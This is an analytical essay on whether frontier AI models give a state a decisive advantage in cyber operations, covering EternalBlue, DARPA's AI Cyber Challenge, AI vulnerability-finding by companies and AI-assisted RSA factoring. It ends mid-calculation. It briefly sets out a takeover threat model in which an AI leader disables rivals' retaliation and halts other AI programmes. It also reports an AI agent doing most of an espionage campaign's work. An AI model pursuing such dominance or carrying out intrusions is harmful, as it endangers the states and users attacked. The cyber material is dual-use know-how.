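# Does Frontier AI Give a State a Decisive Advantage in Cyber Operations?

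## What a decisive cyber advantage would be and how to test for one

Cyber operations use computer networks to spy on, steal from, disrupt or damage other people's systems. States have run them for decades with teams of specialists who find weak points in software and write programs to exploit them. AI models can now do a good part of that work. A few companies own the frontier models, meaning the most capable ones at a given date. This raises the question of whether access to the best models gives a country an edge in cyber operations that its rivals cannot match.

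### Two expectations about AI and power

The usual term for such an edge, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he defined it as a level of technological and other advantages that would let an AI achieve "complete world domination". Other writers have since applied the term to states. For a state, it means a lead large and lasting enough to impose its will on all rivals.

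This is a very high bar, and an attack can do great harm without meeting it. The EA Forum's short reference entry, *Decisive strategic advantage*, points out that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it, and that the advantage is always relative to what others have. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, uses a separate term, "major strategic advantage", for a level that is only enough to threaten human society with catastrophe. A cyberattack that blacked out a rival's cities would prove that the attacker is dangerous, but not that the rival now has to obey it.

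Some people expect AI to give one actor a decisive advantage, a view that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the dominance doctrine. They expect AI systems to take over AI research at some point, so that even a small lead compounds and nobody behind can close it. The leader then weaponises its AI, possibly for cyberwarfare that could completely disable an enemy's means of retaliation and so remove the protection that nuclear weapons now give. Finally, the leader stops all other AI programmes, by threat or by force. People who hold a rival view, the replacement doctrine, expect AI to do much of what humans do, faster and more cheaply, without producing any military technology that lets one actor prevail over everyone else.

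The dominance doctrine is about superintelligence, AI far beyond the best human minds, so evidence from weaker models cannot refute it. But that evidence can show whether a lead in AI has so far had the effects the doctrine depends on.

The other expectation is that AI will be a general-purpose technology, like electricity, which spreads through the whole economy and benefits states that adopt it widely more than those that get it first. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) takes three defining features of such technologies from economists: the technology keeps improving, it has a wide range and variety of uses, and most of its benefit arrives only when other technologies change around it. Swapping a factory's steam engine for an electric motor saved little energy. The big gains came after factories had rebuilt their power systems so that each machine had its own motor. Ding and Dafoe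 argue that the military effects are also broad and delayed, and that they favour armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its weak electrical industry kept it from making full use of electrification. Its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

If AI brings dominance, one state should gain a narrow, exclusive and lasting lead in cyber operations, finding flaws that nobody else can find and widening the gap over time. If AI is more like electricity, many actors should quickly gain the basic ability, and those who use it most widely, in repairing software as much as in attacking it, should benefit most. Cyber capabilities should spread quickly because cyberweapons "need only a computer", as the blogger pimpale writes in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, while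 nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium. Some capable AI models are also open-weight, so anyone can download their trained parameters and run them without the developer's knowledge or consent.

Ding and Dafoe argue that laggards do not automatically catch up in general-purpose technologies, whereas earlier scholars thought these technologies would spread fast and so narrow the gap between armies. A long American lead in cyber operations would therefore fit both expectations, so the test is where the lead comes from. Sole possession of a model would favour the dominance view, while having more engineers, more computers and better habits of using them would make electricity the better comparison.

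### How an intrusion works and where the labour goes

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how someone has configured it, that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working method or program that uses the flaw to do something the system's owner did not permit. A flaw is a zero-day while it has no fix, because the maker either does not know of it or has not repaired it. Once the maker issues a fix, the flaw becomes a known vulnerability, but attackers can still use it against the many users who install fixes late or never. The time to exploit is the interval between a flaw's disclosure or fix and its first observed use in an attack. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, a May 2025 assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), put that interval at days and expected AI to shorten it.

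Security people commonly divide an intrusion into seven stages, following a scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin. Suppose a spy service wants a foreign ministry's documents. In reconnaissance, it gathers names, job titles and details of the ministry's software. In weaponization, it prepares its tools, which may mean finding a vulnerability, writing an exploit and building the malicious program that will run afterwards. In delivery, it sends these to the target, often in a deceptive email. In exploitation, the trick works and the attacker's code runs. In installation, the service leaves something behind that survives a restart, and in command and control it steers this through a hidden channel. In the last stage, actions on objectives, it finds the documents, copies them and sends them out.

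Many intrusions are less elaborate. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a 2026 commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that 82 percent of the intrusions detected in 2025 involved no malicious software. Often the attacker logs in with a stolen password.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) examines which stages of a cyberattack take the most skilled work. Ten offensive security experts at Google estimated how many days a moderately skilled colleague would need, without AI, to repeat each stage of thirteen major attacks since 2010. Weaponization took the largest share of the estimated time, about 36 percent on average, followed by reconnaissance at 19 percent. Actions on objectives took nearly 18 percent, or 11 percent without one outlier, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020. No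 other stage reached 10 percent.

These are guesses by a few people at one company, and only one or two of them made the first estimate for any given attack, so the order matters more than the exact figures. Rodriguez and colleagues assumed a salary of $500,000 a year, which puts the cost of weaponization at about $207,000, or five months of one expert's time. Any large intelligence service can afford that, but it could not hire enough experts to do it for thousands of targets at once. AI labour would therefore mainly let a strong state run more operations, while it could let a weak state run operations it previously could not.

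The NCSC judged in 2025 that attackers were almost certainly already using AI for reconnaissance, researching vulnerabilities and exploits, tricking people into giving access, writing basic malicious software and sifting stolen data. It expected the biggest change to come in finding and exploiting flaws, the most expensive stage. The NCSC and CSIS lean different ways on who would gain most. The NCSC thought that in the near term only highly capable states would get the full benefit in advanced operations, though it also expected AI tools to spread to many more groups. CSIS, drawing on the security company CrowdStrike, sees the largest gains among mid-level groups, which are skilled enough to check an AI's output but too short of staff to work at scale. Both can be right if the most capable states gain new abilities while mid-level groups gain speed, but the gap between the best attackers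 and the rest would widen under the NCSC's pattern and narrow under CSIS's.

The NCSC also thought it unlikely that fully automated advanced attacks would arrive by 2027. Six months after this forecast, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, disclosed an espionage campaign in which an AI agent reportedly did most of the work. The campaign was not fully automated, but it came much closer than the forecast might have led a reader to expect.

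An intrusion needs some things other than labour, such as an informant inside the ministry or a government's willingness to risk being caught. A better model does not obviously supply either.

### What outsiders can measure

Nobody can be sure how a swarm of autonomous drones would perform against a serious enemy until there is a war. Ding and Dafoe note more generally that the output of innovation is much harder to measure in armed forces than in the civilian economy. However, at least some cyber capabilities can be tested without a war.

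In a capture-the-flag test, the testers hide a piece of text, the flag, inside a system, and the model passes if it breaks in and finds it. A cyber range is a larger version, a simulated network in which a human or AI attacker can work through many stages without harming anyone. Rodriguez and colleagues ran Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model of the time, on 50 capture-the-flag challenges, and it solved 11. That score is now out of date, and it depended on the set-up. The model could issue only 30 commands per challenge, and it worked inside an agentic framework, software that lets a model plan, use tools and carry out many steps without a person directing each one. With more commands or a better framework, it might have solved more. But a test system is usually simpler than a company's real network, so a high score can overstate how well a model would do against a real one. Nobody knows very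 well how large either error is.

Outside the laboratory, cyber operations can be studied through public records that have no equivalent for most other weapons. A disclosed flaw normally gets a number in a shared catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, so anyone can look up when the maker fixed it. Security companies that clean up after break-ins publish what they find. An outsider can use these two sources to count discoveries and see how soon attacks follow a fix.

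The most important evidence is probably hidden. States keep some software flaws secret for their own use. Schneier's *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks* cites Michael Rogers, then director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spy service, as saying that the US government tells software makers about 91 percent of the vulnerabilities it discovers. That figure doesn't show how many flaws the government withholds or how useful they are. Successful spying also produces no incident report, because the victim never notices it. The organisations that do publish have their own interests. AI companies gain when their models look powerful, and security companies sell protection. Agencies such as the NCSC base their judgements partly on classified intelligence that readers cannot check.

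### EternalBlue

EternalBlue, which predates AI agents, shows how a cyber lead can arise and disappear. It was an exploit for a flaw in the part of Microsoft Windows that lets computers on a network share files. The NSA developed it and kept it for more than five years without telling Microsoft, then warned the company after learning that someone had probably stolen it. Microsoft issued a fix on 14 March 2017. On 14 April, when the flaw had been publicly known for a month, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put the exploit online for free, having failed to auction its collection of NSA tools. Virus Bulletin's *EternalBlue* (2018) confirms both dates.

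The first large-scale attack using EternalBlue came 28 days after the leak. WannaCry, a program that copied itself from machine to machine and locked the files it found, began spreading on 12 May. It disabled hundreds of thousands of computers in more than 150 countries, according to Tom Bossert, the president's homeland security adviser, who blamed North Korea at a White House briefing that December. NotPetya, which used EternalBlue as one of its ways of spreading, followed on 27 June, 74 days after the leak. A White House statement of February 2018 attributed it to the Russian military and put the damage at billions of dollars. The shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018).

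The security company Symantec's *Buckeye* describes an espionage group that was using NSA-linked tools by March 2016, a year before the leak, though this came to light only in 2019. The tools did not include EternalBlue. The group had a variant of DoublePulsar, a backdoor that the NSA's hackers installed on machines they had broken into, and delivered it with its own exploit tool. Symantec thinks the group most likely rebuilt what it needed from captured network traffic, perhaps after watching an NSA-linked attack. Symantec names no country, but CERT-EU (2019), the computer emergency team of the EU's institutions, calls the group Chinese. Eric Chien of Symantec told CBS News that the attackers had used the tools for two years "without anyone noticing".

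Five questions bring out what happened to the NSA's lead, and they apply just as well to a lead that comes from AI.

| Question | Answer that favours a decisive advantage | Answer that favours a general-purpose technology |
|---|---|---|
| How large is the lead? | The leader can do things that no rival can do at any price | Rivals can do the same things, but more slowly or at greater cost |
| How long does it last? | It lasts for years and grows | Rivals match each advance soon, and any longer lead comes from wider use |
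| Who else has it? | Nobody | Other states, companies and criminals |
| How much do defenders cancel? | Little, because new attacks outrun repairs | Much, wherever defenders adopt the same tools |
| Does it yield lasting power? | Rivals give way on matters they care about | The leader gets secrets or causes damage, and rivals stay independent |

EternalBlue supports the dominance view on size and duration more than one might expect. The exploit worked against a huge number of the world's computers, and the NSA kept it for over five years. That advantage ended abruptly through theft, without any rival having to match the NSA's skill. An AI model might differ because it can keep finding new flaws, whereas one fix from Microsoft could end EternalBlue's usefulness on a given machine. A test should therefore measure how long a state's lead in models lasts, since the life of a single exploit is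 a poor guide to it.

After April 2017, anyone with an internet connection could get it. The Buckeye case is more troubling for a state seeking dominance, because the NSA may have revealed its methods just by using them.

Defenders could have prevented almost all of this. Microsoft's fix was available 59 days before WannaCry, and the worldwide alarm over WannaCry came more than six weeks before NotPetya. Bossert told reporters that the victims differed from everyone else in the quality of their defences, and that Russia and China had suffered badly. He also admitted to some luck, since a programmer had found and used a kill switch in WannaCry. But defenders can't count on users to install a fix, and millions of machines were still open to the exploit in late 2018.

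The last question is the hardest to answer from public evidence. Any intelligence the NSA gathered with EternalBlue in those five years is secret, and it may have been valuable. The states that reused it seem to have gained little. Bossert did not think North Korea had made much money, because victims stopped paying once they heard that payment did not unlock their files. Russia did hit its intended target, since the security company ESET estimated that 80 percent of NotPetya's damage fell in Ukraine, but the White House accounts describe havoc and no concessions. Scholars were already debating whether cyberattacks can force a government to change course, and their standard case was Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's uranium centrifuges.

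## The US government's AI Cyber Challenge, 2023 to 2025

In August 2023, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a public contest to build AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. Unlike the NSA, which had kept EternalBlue to itself, DARPA would require the finalists to give their systems away.

The AI Cyber Challenge drew 42 entrants, who worked on open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Hospitals, banks and utilities depend on this software, and volunteers maintain much of it. DARPA (2024) put the total prize money at $29.5 million. Seven teams won $2 million each at a semifinal in August 2024, and the top three in the 2025 final won a further $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every finalist $50,000 in credit for their models, and Microsoft contributed cloud computing for the semifinal.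 Teams had to agree to publish their systems under a recognised open-source licence to compete in the final and collect prizes.

Each system in the AI Cyber Challenge worked alone on copies of real projects, such as the network analyser Wireshark, into which the organisers had inserted new flaws. No system attacked another, whereas in an earlier DARPA contest, which ended in 2016, machines attacked and defended specially written programs. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the fullest study of the AI Cyber Challenge, reports that a system could earn up to two points for proving that a flaw existed and up to six for repairing it. Several of the study's authors competed in the challenge or helped to run it. The proof was an input that made the program crash or misbehave. That is less than an exploit, because an attacker still has to turn the crash into control of the machine.

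### How an entry worked

All seven finalists used fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it fail. Suppose the target is a library that unpacks compressed files. The fuzzer takes a valid file, changes a few bytes and passes the result to the library through a harness, a small program that feeds data to one part of the code. If the altered file makes the library run code it has not run before, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it further. The test version also contains sanitizers, checks that stop the program when it does something dangerous, such as writing outside its allotted memory.

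Fuzzing requires no understanding of the code, but this also limits what it can find. If the library decompresses the data and then checks it for a particular pattern, random changes to the input will almost never pass that check. A language model can read the check and work out what input would pass.

The winning system, Atlantis, combined the two. Its builders, Team Atlanta, came from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities. Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *ATLANTIS*, describe a process that went roughly like this:

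1. Atlantis received a project, compiled it in several versions and divided its budget for computers and language models among its components.
2. Several fuzzers ran side by side and shared promising inputs, since different fuzzers get stuck in different places.
3. Program analysis helped with the harder checks. One method runs the program on a real input, records the conditions it meets and solves them like equations, to find an input that takes a different path.
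4. Language models read the code and proposed inputs, often by writing a short program to generate them. The fuzzers then varied these, so a near miss could still become a crash.
5. Atlantis reran each crashing input in a copy of the organisers' environment and discarded duplicates. If the task concerned a recent code change, it also confirmed that the input did not crash the older version.
6. Patching agents, built to eight different designs, tried to write a fix. Atlantis rebuilt the program with each proposed fix, reran the crashing input and ran the project's own tests.

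Trail of Bits, a New York security company, came second with a leaner system, Buttercup. Its engineers broke the job into fixed steps, used language models only where older tools fell short, and avoided the most expensive reasoning models. Kim and colleagues credit Buttercup with 28 flaws for $39,600 of computing and model use, and Atlantis with 43 flaws for $103,300. Buttercup therefore cost about $1,400 per flaw, compared with $2,400 for Atlantis, but it scored only 219 points to Atlantis's 393.

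Reliability probably explains much of that gap. Buttercup stopped gaining points partway through, most likely because a Wireshark task needed about a terabyte of disk space. Zhang and colleagues think a system that used only standard techniques, but applied them reliably, would have finished in the top three.

### The final

The scored round began on 26 June 2025 and lasted about 143 hours. The rules prohibited human interaction (Trail of Bits, 2025). The semifinal's total and the repair times below come from *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the slides that Carney, the programme manager, presented in August 2025. The other results come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

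| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to a patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws in the final as 70 and later corrected it to 63, so older accounts have lower percentages. The totals also combine the results of all seven systems, so anyone who downloaded just one should expect it to find fewer flaws.

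Not all of the large improvement since the semifinal comes from better AI. The finalists had another year to work on their systems, the projects were different, and the scoring rules changed. In the semifinal, a team could score for a patch only if its own system had first proved the flaw, whereas in the final the organisers tested patches against every team's proofs.

The systems analysed 54 million lines of code at an average cost of about $152 per task. Carney defines a task as any one scored success, which could be a proof, a patch, a correct verdict on a bug report or a bundle linking these together. The cost per flaw was much higher, partly because several teams often found the same one. The seven teams spent $359,000 between them, or about $5,000 for each distinct flaw, planted or real. The total leaves out two years of engineers' time, but even so, any intelligence service could afford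 it.

### What planted flaws can and cannot show

Nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains, but planting flaws gives a known total against which to measure a tool's results. The organisers wrote most of the planted flaws specially for the contest, so a model could not have remembered those from its training data. The contest is therefore good evidence that AI systems could find and repair unfamiliar flaws in large programs by mid-2025.

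The result is weaker evidence that the systems could find difficult flaws. Zhang and colleagues later ran ordinary fuzzing, with no language model, and found 34 of the 63 flaws. These included 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. The organisers had made some flaws easy to find so that they could test repair.

The contestants found 22 flaws that this fuzzing missed, and language models probably account for most of these finds. In 15 of those cases, however, the system was given the lines of code that had just changed. An attacker has the same hint when a software maker publishes a fix, but not when searching old code for a zero-day. The organisers also supplied the harnesses for all the scored tasks, so the systems did not have to work out how to feed input to the code.

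Repairs are harder to judge, because a patch can pass every automatic test and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues had two experts read 53 patches that had passed such tests, all from Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding tool. The experts found 20 of them faulty, including some that stopped the crash without removing its cause. The more accurate finalists did better, with 16 to 21 percent of their patches wrong. The contest's judges checked patches by hand before awarding points, but a volunteer maintainer may not have time to check them this way.

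The real flaws avoid the problem of artificial difficulty, but they are hard to count. DARPA announced 18 in August 2025, with 11 patches, all for Java programs. Zhang and colleagues count 25, of which the systems patched 12. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, a review for the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), reports that engineers reproduced 27 candidates but that some were not security problems. One project tells its users to expect errors when it processes documents, so such an error did not count as a vulnerability. Other candidates already had fixes by the time the engineers got to them.

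### Giving the capability away

The United States paid for tools that could find unknown software flaws cheaply, then made them available to everyone, including China, Russia and North Korea. Releasing them would be a very strange decision if such tools could give one state a decisive advantage.

The argument for releasing the tools publicly is that rivals and allies run the same open-source software. A flaw in a common library exposes American hospitals along with everyone else, and one good repair protects every user who installs it. The repair also stops foreign spy services from using the flaw against those users. A secret tool could help with some repairs, but many of the scattered volunteers who maintain the software could not get access to it. In DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast, Michael Brown of Trail of Bits made the familiar point that defenders have to protect everything all the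 time, while an attacker needs only one opening. Cheap automation should therefore help defenders more, because they have more work to do.

The counterargument is that finding a flaw helps an attacker immediately, while a defender still has to repair it properly and get the repair onto people's machines. WannaCry spread even though a fix was already available. Attackers also don't need the systems to write correct patches. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that others could adapt the systems to produce exploits automatically, or use the real flaws found in the contest before fixes reach users. They answer that the systems also repair flaws, which is true, but an attacker can leave the repair function off. The organisers reported the real flaws privately and withheld the details until a fix was out or, normally, 90 days had passed. That policy covers only the flaws found in the contest, and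 someone who downloads a copy of a system could use it to find others.

The disagreement is mostly about who would use the tools sooner and more widely. Keeping the systems secret would probably have protected a modest engineering lead for a short time, since the fuzzers were largely public already and South Korean institutions had helped build the winning entry. The published systems also did not include the commercial models they relied on. All of the finalists' spending on language models went to American companies, about 94 percent to Anthropic and OpenAI and the rest to Google and xAI, so a foreign user would need access to American models or a good substitute. Any exclusive American advantage was in the models, and American companies were selling access to them.

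### The tools in 2026

For months after the release, the main obstacle to using the tools was that most of them barely worked outside the contest. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, found all seven "largely unusable outside their original teams". DARPA had published the code, but the teams had written it for a cloud set-up that closed after the final. Atlantis needed more than 20 cloud machines and could not take on a new project without that set-up. There were partial exceptions, such as a version of Buttercup, released by Trail of Bits, that ran on a laptop.

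Chin and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Atlantis, built a common platform called OSS-CRS to run such systems on ordinary computers. After moving Atlantis onto it, they found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them serious, in eight projects. OpenSSF took over the platform as a community project in April 2026. By then Team Atlanta had used it to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, according to *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026).

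DARPA set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who found and fixed flaws in important software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and collected $830,000. The fourth-placed team, FuzzingBrain, lists 62 flaws it has found since the contest, of which maintainers have confirmed 43 and fixed 36. These are real flaws in software that people use, so they are better evidence of the tools' value than the contest scores.

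The organisations DARPA most wanted to protect have been slow to adopt the teams' systems. Theori, which placed third, turned its system into a commercial product, but its researcher Tyler Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that it had signed up "fewer than five" operators of critical infrastructure. Some operators did not see how the tools would work on their equipment, and others could not get permission to use them. Trail of Bits had more success working with the US health department to look for flaws in medical devices, though it had to build a new system to do so.

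People also still need to check AI-written patches. Diecks reports that the OSS-CRS team reviewed 630 of them by hand and found 20 to 40 percent wrong, even though they had passed every automatic test. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two newer models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on six complicated real vulnerabilities and found that few of the patches fully worked. Six hard cases cannot give a general failure rate, but both results suggest that AI has reduced the cost of finding flaws faster than the cost of repairing them.

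Nobody outside the agencies concerned knows whether rival states have used the tools. DARPA, the teams and OpenSSF describe only defensive work, but a spy service that scanned open-source code on its own computers would leave no trace. Such a service may also need these tools less now that language models are better at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, rose from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026. The service it announces offers open-source projects free scans by Anthropic's strongest models.

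## Companies, not spy agencies, at the visible frontier of finding flaws

The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge planted most of the flaws in its software. Since late 2024, several companies have run AI systems on software in everyday use, whose maintainers decide whether a reported flaw is real. On the public record, these companies are well ahead of any government, but spy agencies rarely publish what they find, so that record may be a poor guide to who leads.

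### What the companies have found

Google was early to use AI for this work. Its DeepMind laboratory and its bug-hunting team, Project Zero, built Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches software for unknown flaws. Google's *A summer of security* dates the agent's first real find, a memory error in the widely used database engine SQLite, to November 2024. According to ITPro's *Google’s Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability*, Google believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory error in widely used software. Google kept the claim that narrow because other AI tools had already found flaws of other types.

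Big Sleep's next SQLite case, in the summer of 2025, involved a critical flaw that Google Cloud said only attackers knew about and were about to use. Google found it by combining the agent with the work of its threat intelligence group, and so prevented the attack. However, Google would not explain how it did this, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the work Big Sleep did, or check that an attack was coming.

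XBOW, a start-up, took its system to HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to report flaws, often for a reward. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* describes the process. Language models and staff read each company's rules to work out which websites the system was allowed to attack. Software then scored the sites by how promising they were and grouped near-identical ones so the system would not test the same site twice. The system attacked from outside, without seeing the source code. A separate validator checked each finding, for example by opening the web page in a browser to see whether the attacker's script ran. XBOW's security team reviewed every report before sending it, as HackerOne's policy on automated tools required.

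The validators matter a great deal. In NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a professor who works on XBOW, advised people "not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability". He favours checks by ordinary code, though XBOW says a language model sometimes does the checking.

XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 reports and reached the top of HackerOne's US ranking in 2025. By the time of its account, companies had resolved 130 of the flaws and accepted another 303, most of which they had not fixed. They had rejected 208 reports as duplicates and classed 209 as informative. These figures do not fit XBOW's statement that the companies confirmed every submission. In the 90 days before the account, the companies had rated 54 of its flaws critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low.

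Most of these flaws would help a spy service only against the company whose website had them. One exception, a flaw in a remote-access product from Palo Alto Networks, affected more than 2,000 machines. In August 2025, XBOW (2025) announced that it would stop competing for the ranking and focus on testing customers' software before release.

Another start-up, AISLE, has an impressive record of finding flaws in software that experts had already searched for years. Its best-known target is OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic. Stanislav Fort of AISLE counts 20 flaws that the company found in three OpenSSL releases between September 2025 and April 2026 (*AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*). The January release fixed twelve flaws, and OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits AISLE with finding all of them, one jointly with a researcher from another firm. Three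 of the twelve had entered the code between 1998 and 2000.

OpenSSL's maintainers rated 16 of the 20 flaws low severity, three moderate and one high. The high-severity flaw is in code that reads a type of encrypted message. An attacker could send a message with an oversized value, which the program would copy into too small a space before checking any key. That could crash the program or perhaps let the attacker run code on the machine. AISLE's staff choose the targets and review reports and fixes for prominent projects, but the company says the search is automatic. OpenSSL adopted fixes that AISLE's system had written for ten of the flaws.

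There is less public evidence about OpenAI's scanner, Codex Security. The best of it comes from curl, a data-transfer tool installed on billions of devices. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, credits Codex Security and two other tools, AISLE and Zeropath, with prompting 200 to 300 fixes in eight to ten months. Probably a dozen or more were for confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg did not divide the credit among the tools, so OpenAI's share is unknown. OpenAI also funds more searching through a programme called Daybreak, but that spending doesn't show how good its scanner is.

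In August 2026, Stenberg posted that Codex Security and Mythos, a model that Anthropic restricts because of its hacking ability, were finding nothing more in curl. AISLE then ran its system and sent curl 29 reports. Within days, curl's security team had accepted six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity (Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*). According to AISLE (2026), one report was a false positive and the rest were valid minor bugs. AISLE chose which result to publicise, and the companies have not disclosed what each search cost. Still, Stenberg had posted the other tools' empty results before AISLE began, and curl's own team judged the reports.

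Fort concludes that the advantage in finding flaws comes from the system built around a model, not the model itself. If so, owning the best model gives a state less of an advantage than the dominance view requires. Fort has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and AISLE's system uses several models, possibly including those of the companies it beat. But Epoch AI, a research group that does not sell a scanner, also finds in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that AI was very good at finding flaws before Mythos, and that Mythos's clearest advance was in writing exploits. A spy service needs working exploits for particular targets, and counts of mostly minor flaws are a poor measure of the ability to produce them.

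### Cryptography

Signals intelligence agencies have a long history of secret leads in cryptography. Britain's GCHQ worked out the essentials of RSA, a widely used encryption method, in 1973, four years before its public inventors did, and kept the work secret until 1997. RSA is secure only as long as nobody can factor a very large number into the two primes multiplied to make it.

In September 2026, engineers at two AI companies broke the public record for factoring an RSA challenge number, which had stood at 829 bits since 2020. Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September with the company's Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September with Claude, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). Anyone can check either result by multiplying the factors and comparing the product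 with the original number.

The agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors and ran it on idle machines. They did not need a new mathematical method, so AI mainly supplied engineering labour. Weis said that 1024-bit keys, which some older systems still use, are now vulnerable to many organisations with large fleets of these processors.

Google DeepMind followed in November by announcing two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA that its agents had found within weeks, with guidance from human experts. One bypasses older protections on digital signatures and the other concerns factoring 1024-bit keys in bulk, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (November 2026).

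These results put companies at the public frontier in the agencies' own speciality. But public results are only a lower bound on what anyone can do. An agency with enough computers could have factored 1024-bit keys years ago, and it would have had good reason to keep this secret, since its targets would have switched to longer keys if they had known. Many other organisations can now try it too.

### What agencies may be hiding

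Unseen attackers are sometimes ahead of the companies. Whoever was preparing to use the SQLite flaw in 2025 had found it before Google did, and the NSA knew about the flaw behind EternalBlue before Microsoft did. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, thinks that for every zero-day Google can trace to AI, there are probably many more (Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026)). Google also reports that North Korean and Chinese state hackers are experimenting with AI to exploit flaws, though it cannot assess operations it doesn't detect.

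Agencies buy commercial models, and the NSA uses Mythos. An agency with a much better general model of its own would have less reason to do so. This suggests that agencies don't have such a model, but it isn't conclusive, because an agency might also want to know what its rivals can buy, or to give its defensive teams a tool they can use outside secret networks.

Buying from companies is also not new. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, found a well-established market in which private firms wrote exploits and sold them to governments. One developer knew of more than 18 firms selling in the United States alone. Buying tools therefore doesn't show that an agency is weak, since the agency can combine purchases from many sellers with what its own people find.

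Training a frontier model takes enormous data centres and scarce AI researchers, and an agency would struggle to assemble either without anyone noticing. But searching for flaws with a finished model takes far less computing power, and it draws on skills that agencies have built up over decades, such as knowing which targets matter and how to turn a minor flaw into a reliable way in. If Fort is right about how much the surrounding system matters, an agency could get more out of a model that anyone can buy than the model's makers do.

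Companies almost certainly have better AI models than spy agencies. They are probably at least level with agencies in finding flaws in popular open-source code, where so many companies are now searching. Agencies may well be ahead in developing exploits that work against well-defended targets, but no public evidence could settle this.

Part of the frontier is hidden because government rules let agencies keep flaws secret. The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw. Several agencies weigh the flaw's value for spying against the danger of leaving it open. Disclosing it lets the maker repair it, and the government gradually loses the use of it, but if the agencies keep it secret, someone else may find it and use it against Americans. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out in 2017 that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws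 last long enough, agencies acting in good faith would seldom vote to share anything from the NSA's stockpile. The decision therefore depends heavily on how often two parties find the same flaw, and AI is likely to change that rate.

### The arithmetic of a secret stockpile

In a 2017 study, Ablon and Bogart examined records of 207 exploits from a private group of developers, which they call BUSBY. The records covered 2002 to 2016, and by the end of that period outsiders had discovered and disclosed about 40 percent of the underlying flaws. Exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years after BUSBY found the flaw, but a quarter lasted 18 months or less and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found about 5.7 percent of BUSBY's stock of flaws.

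*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) looked instead at 2,679 flaws reported to the makers of Chrome, Android, Firefox and OpenSSL. Of these, 12.7 percent had been reported independently by at least two parties. The rate ranged from 3.5 percent for OpenSSL (two flaws out of 57) to 21.9 percent for Android. The OpenSSL figure is surely too low, since the project's records omit the second discovery of Heartbleed, a notorious flaw that two teams found within days of each other in 2014.

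Neither study observed a government's stockpile. The first version of *Taking Stock* suggested that rediscovery of flaws kept by the US government might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year, but Herr and colleagues removed that thought experiment from the revised edition. They also looked at five serious flaws in the Shadow Brokers' leak of NSA tools and noted that someone else had already discovered one of them. Five flaws are too few to generalize from, and nobody knows what share of the NSA's flaws leaked.

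Suppose an agency finds a steady number of flaws each year and loses a steady share of those it holds, because someone else reports them or the maker rewrites the code. The stockpile grows until yearly losses equal yearly finds. At that point:

stockpile = flaws found per year ÷ share lost per year

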